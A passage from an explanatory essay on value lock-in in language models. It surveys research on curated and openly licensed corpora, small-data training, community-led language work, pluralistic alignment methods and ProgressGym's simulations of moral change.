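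None of the companies' proposals deals with value lock-in, and a long pause could make it slightly worse. While developers hold back new models, people go on using old ones, whose training text gets older every month. A limit based on perplexity would also give developers a reason not to update their models if the test used recent writing. Models are worse at predicting text written after their training cutoff, as Lazaridou and colleagues found in 2021, so updating a model would bring it closer to the limit even if nothing else about it improved.

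## Research directions other than scale and what they have shown

Bender and colleagues ended their case against scale by asking for methods that are "effective without being endlessly data hungry". Researchers have since tried several. Most change the training corpus, and a few change how developers train a model afterwards. These methods could interrupt value lock-in at different points, for example by correcting an unbalanced corpus, keeping it current or stopping models from learning from their own output. Few researchers working on them have checked whether this happens.

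### Documented and openly licensed corpora

Bender and colleagues want developers to avoid documentation debt by collecting only as much text as they have the resources to document. This is practical if people document whole sources, such as an archive or a website, instead of single pages. If describing a web page takes five minutes, 10,000 hours of work will cover only 120,000 pages, about one three-thousandth of C4.

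Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the 2021 paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", had each already helped design a form for documenting training data. In 2018, Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements, which record why the texts were chosen, which variety of a language they are in, and who the speakers and annotators were. Gebru and others proposed datasheets the same year, which also cover how the data was collected and cleaned and who will maintain it. Both forms make the limits of a corpus hard to overlook, because a developer has to write down, for example, that it ends in 2022 or that most of its writers are men under 30. They don't change the balance or age of the corpus.

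The most ambitious attempt to follow this advice was BigScience, a collaboration of about a thousand researchers that included McMillan-Major and Mitchell. Its ROOTS corpus (2022) holds 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 natural and 13 programming languages. Participants chose and documented the sources for 62 percent of it, and the rest came from OSCAR, a filtered web crawl. BigScience used ROOTS to train BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3. People can therefore deliberately choose most of the training text for a model of that size, although BLOOM was weaker in English than the best models of its time.

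More recent projects select text mainly by its licence. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered eight terabytes from 30 sources whose text is in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. They hand-picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels and manually inspected the 1,000 web domains that supplied the most text. To compare the Common Pile with other corpora, they trained identical small models on 28 billion tokens from each. The Common Pile model beat those trained on three other openly licensed corpora on every test. The FineWeb model did best on most tests, but the Common Pile model did better on scientific and school knowledge.

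They also trained two models with seven billion parameters, called Comma, on one and two trillion tokens. The one-trillion-token model beat older models of the same size and training budget, such as the original Llama, on more than half of the tests. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat both Comma models on most of the tests.

A corpus chosen by licence can be well documented and legally sound, yet more dated and less varied than a web crawl, which matters for lock-in. The small model trained on the Common Pile did badly on everyday common sense, possibly because the corpus contains little from personal blogs or about hobbies and sport. Few people attach an open licence to what they write, so much of the text comes from institutions. Much of it is also old. The corpus includes US books from before 1929, patents going back to 1782 and 365 years of American court decisions.

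Kandpal and colleagues removed text that a toxicity classifier flagged, and such classifiers have often mistaken reclaimed slurs for abuse. However, they also left out datasets written by language models, because it is unsettled who may license such text. This removes one way for models to learn from earlier models.

Other developers have built on this work. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained only on the Common Pile. In its developers' tests, TinyComma outperformed other open models of its size. *The German Commons* (Gienapp and Schlatt, 2025) collects 154.56 billion tokens of openly licensed German text from 41 sources.

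*Dynaword* (2025) deals more directly with outdated text. Most open corpora are released once, whereas contributors keep correcting and extending a Dynaword corpus, as programmers do with open-source software. A movement could add its own writing to such a corpus, but that would help only if developers then trained on the new version and gave the new text enough weight.

Developers in general are not documenting their corpora any better. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documents for 41 models or groups of models against 24 requirements for describing pretraining, and on average the documents met 8.9. The average was 16.1 for models released with training data and code, and 5.2 for models released with little more than their parameters, partly because releasing data and code counts towards the score. Only two of the 41 adequately reported the mix of languages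 in the corpus, and only three the mix of subjects.

Later versions often disclosed less than earlier ones. In 24 comparisons between consecutive releases in the same family, the score fell 11 times and rose six times. Meta's report on the first Llama listed its data sources and the share of training text from each, but the later reports contain no equivalent list. A low score reflects only the published documents, and a company may keep better records internally. The audit also left out models available only as an online service, so it does not cover the most popular chatbots.

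### Learning from less text

A method that learned well from little text would make the 2021 rule practical. The BabyLM challenge is a yearly competition to find one, in which participants train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder track. The larger limit is meant to be close to the number of words a person might encounter in their first 13 years, according to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025). One person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day could read 100 million words in about 830 days, and ten people could divide the work and finish in under three months. A team could therefore decide whether to include each text in such a corpus, which nobody can do with 15 trillion tokens.

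In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) compared the new entries with baselines, including the previous year's winning design. They scored each model on language tasks and on how closely it resembled human learners, for instance in whether the words it gave low probability were the ones people found surprising.

| Measure | 100 million words, best new entry | 100 million words, best baseline | 10 million words, best new entry | 10 million words, best baseline |
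|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | 58.4 | 63.0 | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| Likeness to human learners | 23.6 | 26.5 | 31.5 | 19.8 |

No new entry beat the previous winner's design in the larger track. Still, these models learn grammar well. Some entries were comparable to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on a test of whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. They did worse than the Llama model on tasks such as judging whether one statement follows from another.

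The challenge has also produced mixed evidence on whether good design can replace computation. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that entries trained with more computation scored markedly higher, even with little text. For the third challenge, the organisers limited how often a model could train on the same text, and the link between computation and score largely disappeared in the two text-only tracks.

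Such models cannot reliably learn from examples in a prompt, a weakness that bears on lock-in. Charpentier and colleagues cite research in which the mechanism for this kind of learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A user could not teach one of these models a new pronoun by showing it a few sentences. Someone would have to retrain it, although retraining a model this small takes little compute.

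A small corpus can also be unbalanced or out of date. About a quarter of BabyLM's standard 100 million words comes from children's stories on Project Gutenberg, most of which are old enough to be out of copyright. According to BabyLM's website, the 2026 datasets are "detoxified", which could remove reclaimed slurs along with abuse. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese, but many languages have no suitable public corpus. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) gives isiXhosa, a South African language, as an example.

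Some developers train small but practical models on a much larger amount of strictly selected text. This saves computation, but it can make the corpus less balanced, as FineWeb-Edu's educational filter did.

### Corpora built around varieties of language

Jack Grieve and others, in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (2024), propose choosing training text by the kind of language it represents. Sociolinguists call this a variety and define it by who uses it, in what situation and when, as with present-day Nigerian newspaper English. Grieve and others argue that every language model represents some variety, whether or not its developer chose one, and that social bias can arise when the corpus represents that variety badly. They recommend that developers first define the variety they want and then collect texts that reflect its makeup, including its dialects and genres. A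 developer who wanted current English would also have to keep collecting new texts.

This would address both imbalance and age. Part of it resembles how pollsters weight survey answers. In the earlier invented example, a group that made up 10 percent of the population had written 3.4 percent of the corpus. If the developer shows the model each of the group's pages 3.2 times, the group's share rises to 10 percent. Kandpal and colleagues repeated their smaller sources about six times, though they did so to improve quality, not balance. Repetition cannot recover the views of people whose pages never reached the corpus, and developers can use it only if they know who wrote what.

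The proposal is theoretical, and Grieve and others did not train a model to test it. Its benefit to social movements is also limited, because movements begin as minorities and an accurate record of current usage favours the words they are trying to replace. If 5 percent of speakers use a new term, it will appear about 5 percent of the time in a perfectly representative corpus, and a model that reproduces this rate will mostly write the old term. Bender and colleagues wanted curators to seek out underrepresented communities, which can mean giving them more than their proportional share of the data.

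### Work led by the communities concerned

Speakers of a language can also build the technology themselves. Bender and colleagues cite Masakhane, a network of researchers and volunteers who work on African languages, as an example that does not require terabytes of text. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020), by Wilhelmina Nekoto and others, describes how people without formal training in the field joined as translators, data collectors and evaluators. Together they produced translation benchmarks for more than 30 languages, and people assessed the translations for about a third of them.

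African Next Voices, a more recent project run by institutions in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, had recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages by 2025. At 150 words a minute, that is about 81 million words, or an average of 4.5 million per language, less than half the text in BabyLM's harder track. Speech recordings can include people who write little online. The 2021 paper makes a similar suggestion, citing movements to decolonise education, which turned to oral histories because written sources overrepresent colonial views.

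Community control could weaken lock-in because the corpus contains more of a group's own language and members can decide how a translation system or filter should treat a contested word. But communities also have dominant members and outdated norms. Nobody has compared how quickly community-led and commercial systems adopt new usage.

Staying independent of the large companies' models is also hard. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil model trained from scratch, which its developers offer as a guide for under-represented languages. They used models such as Claude and GPT to plan the work, write code and write users' questions for the training conversations, but not to write the answers the Tamil model would learn from. An audit found two places where text from such models had got in anyway.

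The Tamil model may have inherited some values from the open models that wrote the permitted answers, much as small models picked up political leanings from opinionated versions of Llama. Licences were also an obstacle. The developers had asked two organisations for permission to train on the output of their text-recognition tools, but neither had agreed by October 26, 2026.

### Planning before building

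Bender and colleagues recommend two planning methods from outside the field. One is the pre-mortem, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works backwards to possible causes. A team building a recruitment tool might imagine campaigners in 2030 accusing the tool of keeping a demeaning job title in use. The team could trace this to an old corpus or a style guide nobody had revised, and appoint someone to review the wording every year.

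Value sensitive design starts with the people a technology will affect, including those who never use it. For the recruitment tool, that means applicants as well as employers. Developers find out what these people value, for instance by writing scenarios or consulting a panel of people with relevant experience, and design the system accordingly. Both methods work best early, before a team becomes too committed to its plan to change it.

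These methods could catch a problem at any step from the choice of training text to the model's effect on a social movement, but no major developer appears to have published a pre-mortem or a value sensitive design study of a language model. BigScience came closest when it adopted an ethical charter. Leading companies test for dangerous behaviour before a release, which resembles a pre-mortem in some ways, but they concentrate on misuse and loss of control. Without a comparison of teams that did and did not use the methods, it is impossible to tell whether they change the finished model.

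The 2021 paper also raises the possibility of watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that let software recognise generated text. Developers could then exclude this text from later training data, which would weaken the feedback loop. Watermarks would not identify text from models that lack them, or articles in which people repeat a chatbot's ideas in their own words.

### Training for more than one view

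Developers can also try to preserve disagreement during post-training. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and others distinguish three aims: a model could present the range of reasonable answers, take a particular perspective on request, or give each answer as often as a chosen population would. Under the third aim, a phrase that 10 percent of people prefer would appear about 10 percent of the time, whereas preference training can exaggerate the majority's preference until the phrase disappears. Sorensen and others also report evidence that standard post-training makes models' answers match those of populations less closely.

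*Modular Pluralism* (2024), by Shangbin Feng and others, describes a way to combine a large model with small ones, each trained on text from a particular community. The small models comment on a user's question, and the large model summarises the comments or chooses among them. If a community is missing, the developer can add a small model for it without retraining the large one. Feng and others tested the idea with several large models, including ChatGPT, and found that the answers covered different values better. A movement could in theory train and update its own small model, though somebody would still have to decide which communities get one.

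DARLING, a method that Tianjian Li and others introduced in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), rewards variety during reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a classifier sorts them into groups with the same meaning. In outline, each answer then receives

reward = quality × diversity

where diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. Suppose a model writes eight answers of quality 0.8, and seven of them mean the same. The unusual answer gets 0.8 × 7/7 = 0.8, and each of the others gets 0.8 × 1/7, or about 0.11. Li and others found that models trained this way gave more varied answers than models trained for quality alone. Their answers were also better, in creative writing as well as in competition mathematics.

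This could counteract homogenization, but it would not necessarily protect new framings. If two answers differ only in whether they use "undocumented" or "illegal", the classifier will probably treat them as having the same meaning, so the less common word earns no extra reward. A model could also write very different story endings that all assume the same moral outlook. Li and others did not measure values.

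### ProgressGym and moral change

Of these projects, only *ProgressGym* starts from value lock-in. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that a model aligned with today's preferences will reinforce today's moral mistakes. They propose "progress alignment", in which a model learns from the past how moral views change. Qiu later also led the work on the lock-in hypothesis.

"ProgressGym: Alignment with a Millennium of Moral Progress" presents 18 language models meant to represent people from different centuries. The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of mostly English text from 1221 to 2022. For each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, they further trained two versions of Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on text from that century alone. When asked how God and the king are related, the larger thirteenth-century model answers that God is the ultimate ruler over everyone,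 including the king, while the larger twenty-first-century model answers that it depends on the cultural and religious context.

To compare values, the researchers put 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas, priorities and worldviews to a model and summarise its answers in 19 numbers. They measure the similarity of two models by the cosine, as other researchers do with embeddings. Qiu and colleagues then set three tasks:

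1. *Follow.* An AI model learns the preferences of each century's stand-in in turn. Its score is its similarity to the current stand-in, added up over the centuries, with a maximum of 8.
2. *Predict.* The AI gets the same information, but similarity to later centuries counts for more. The maximum is 45.
3. *Coevolve.* The AI also influences the simulated people. In each round, the researchers train the simulated people on answers from the next century's stand-in and on the AI's answers, then measure how close these people are to later centuries. The maximum is again 45.

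The third task simulates the feedback loop that Bender and colleagues feared. An AI that keeps old values will probably slow change in the simulated people's values.

Qiu and colleagues tried two kinds of method. One simply retrains the AI on the newest preferences. The other extrapolates past changes and trains the AI on the forecast. A straight line through the last two centuries, or a curve through the last three, gives

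one century ahead: x(n+1) = 2x(n) − x(n−1)

two centuries ahead: x(n+2) = 6x(n) − 8x(n−1) + 3x(n−2)

If acceptance of a norm rose from 30 to 50 percent in a century, the straight line predicts 70 percent a century later. If acceptance was 20 percent a century before it reached 30, the curve predicts 120 percent two centuries ahead, which is impossible. In the experiments, *x* is a preference for one of two answers, coded as +1 or −1, and a forecast outside that range counts as a stronger preference.

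These results are for DPO, the simpler form of preference training described earlier. The results for the first two tasks come from the version in which each round of training builds on the last.

| What the AI learns from | Follow (of 8) | Predict (of 45) | Coevolve (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest preferences | 7.03 | 31.7 | 36.7 |
| Straight-line forecast, one century ahead | 6.95 | 31.3 | 36.5 |
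| Curved forecast, two centuries ahead | 6.68 | 30.1 | 39.0 |

Forecasting did not help on the prediction task, where following the newest preferences scored highest. The curved forecast did best on the Coevolve task, but only by a tiny margin, since following the newest preferences reached 38.6 when the researchers used a reward model instead of DPO. Training with a reward model was unstable and sometimes ruined a model's ability to follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory, and they tested only the smaller models.

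It is hard to tell how much lock-in any of the methods prevented, because the published results include no simulation without an AI and none with an AI that learns once and never changes. High scores may also be easy to get, because the stand-ins for different centuries were very similar on some moral measures. An unchanging model with a similarity of 0.9 to every century would score 7.2 on the Follow task, higher than any method in the study.

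Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their stand-ins reflect historical trends only to a limited degree. Llama 3 had been trained on modern text before it was trained on the old books. The researchers also used another modern model to clean up the old texts and put them into modern English, which may have removed some of their distinctive features.

### Whether moral change is progress

The main philosophical objection to ProgressGym is that its scoring treats later values as better ones. For each century, the Predict and Coevolve tasks take the highest similarity between the AI's or the simulated people's values and those of that century or any later one, then add up the results. With only three centuries, a model with similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 to the first, second and third would score 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.8. A model with the same similarities in reverse order would score 0.9 + 0.9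 + 0.9 = 2.7, only because the century it most resembles came later.

Qiu and colleagues call their approach value-neutral because they make no assumption in advance about the direction of moral progress. They did not write a list of correct values, but equating progress with whatever happened next is also a moral judgement, and sometimes a bad one. In the study of models trained on books from single decades, the association of Islam with defacing a monument rose from 38 to 48 percent between the last two models, so a straight-line forecast for the 2020s would be 58 percent. A developer who aligned a model with that forecast would make it more prejudiced than its time.

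The best argument for the approach is that such reversals are short, and that over centuries the trend includes the abolition of slavery and of many cruel punishments. But people today judge the past by present standards, so any long trend that led to those standards tends to look like progress. The text in ProgressGym's corpus, for example, becomes much less religious after the seventeenth century, a change most thirteenth-century readers would have considered a catastrophe.

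Aligning a model with present values also rests on an assumption, that those values are good enough to keep. The Follow task avoids the worst of both problems because it requires no view about progress, only that a model keep up with people as they change their minds. If developers instead trained chatbots on forecasts, they would push users towards opinions that most of them do not hold, and this alone might make the forecasts come true.

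Extrapolation also cannot produce new moral concepts, as Qiu and colleagues recognise. Their methods project the answers to a fixed set of questions, and in 1973 nobody could have included a question about "sexual harassment". They suggest AI systems could help with moral philosophy instead, but did not test this. Their methods also move in steps of a century, far too long to capture a movement like MeToo, which changed norms within months.

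### How the directions compare

| Direction | What it could weaken | Largest model involved | Tested against value lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented and open corpora | Imbalance in the corpus; its age, if people keep adding text | BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | No |
| Learning from less text | Imbalance and age, if people choose the text well | About 120 million parameters in the standard BabyLM baseline | No |
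| Corpora built around varieties | Imbalance and age | None | No |
| Community-led work | Imbalance; misreading of a group's language | Mostly small translation and speech models | No |
| Planning methods | Potentially every step | No published case | No |
| Pluralistic training | Exaggerated majorities; homogenization | Commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT | No, only for variety and coverage |
| ProgressGym | Outdated values; the feedback loop | 8 billion parameters in the tests | Yes, in simulation |

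The research directions that bear most directly on lock-in have been tried on the smallest models or only in simulations. The exceptions are curation and pluralistic training, which work with large models and can be combined. A company could pretrain on a web crawl, give extra weight to recent text from well-documented sources, and then use post-training that preserves minority answers. These methods do not require giving up scale, so they depart less from large models than the alternatives Bender and colleagues had in mind.

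Open corpora also make it affordable to test for lock-in. Kandpal and colleagues have published the Common Pile, their code and intermediate versions of their models. Researchers could train two small models on the Common Pile, one with its old books, patents and court decisions and one with recent text replacing them, and give both the same post-training. They could then ask both models for job advertisements, news summaries and advice on subjects where usage has changed, without mentioning the change, and have people from the groups concerned judge the wording. If the two models wrote alike, the age of the corpus would matter little after post-training, and developers would do better to spend money on the people who rate answers for post-training than on newer text.
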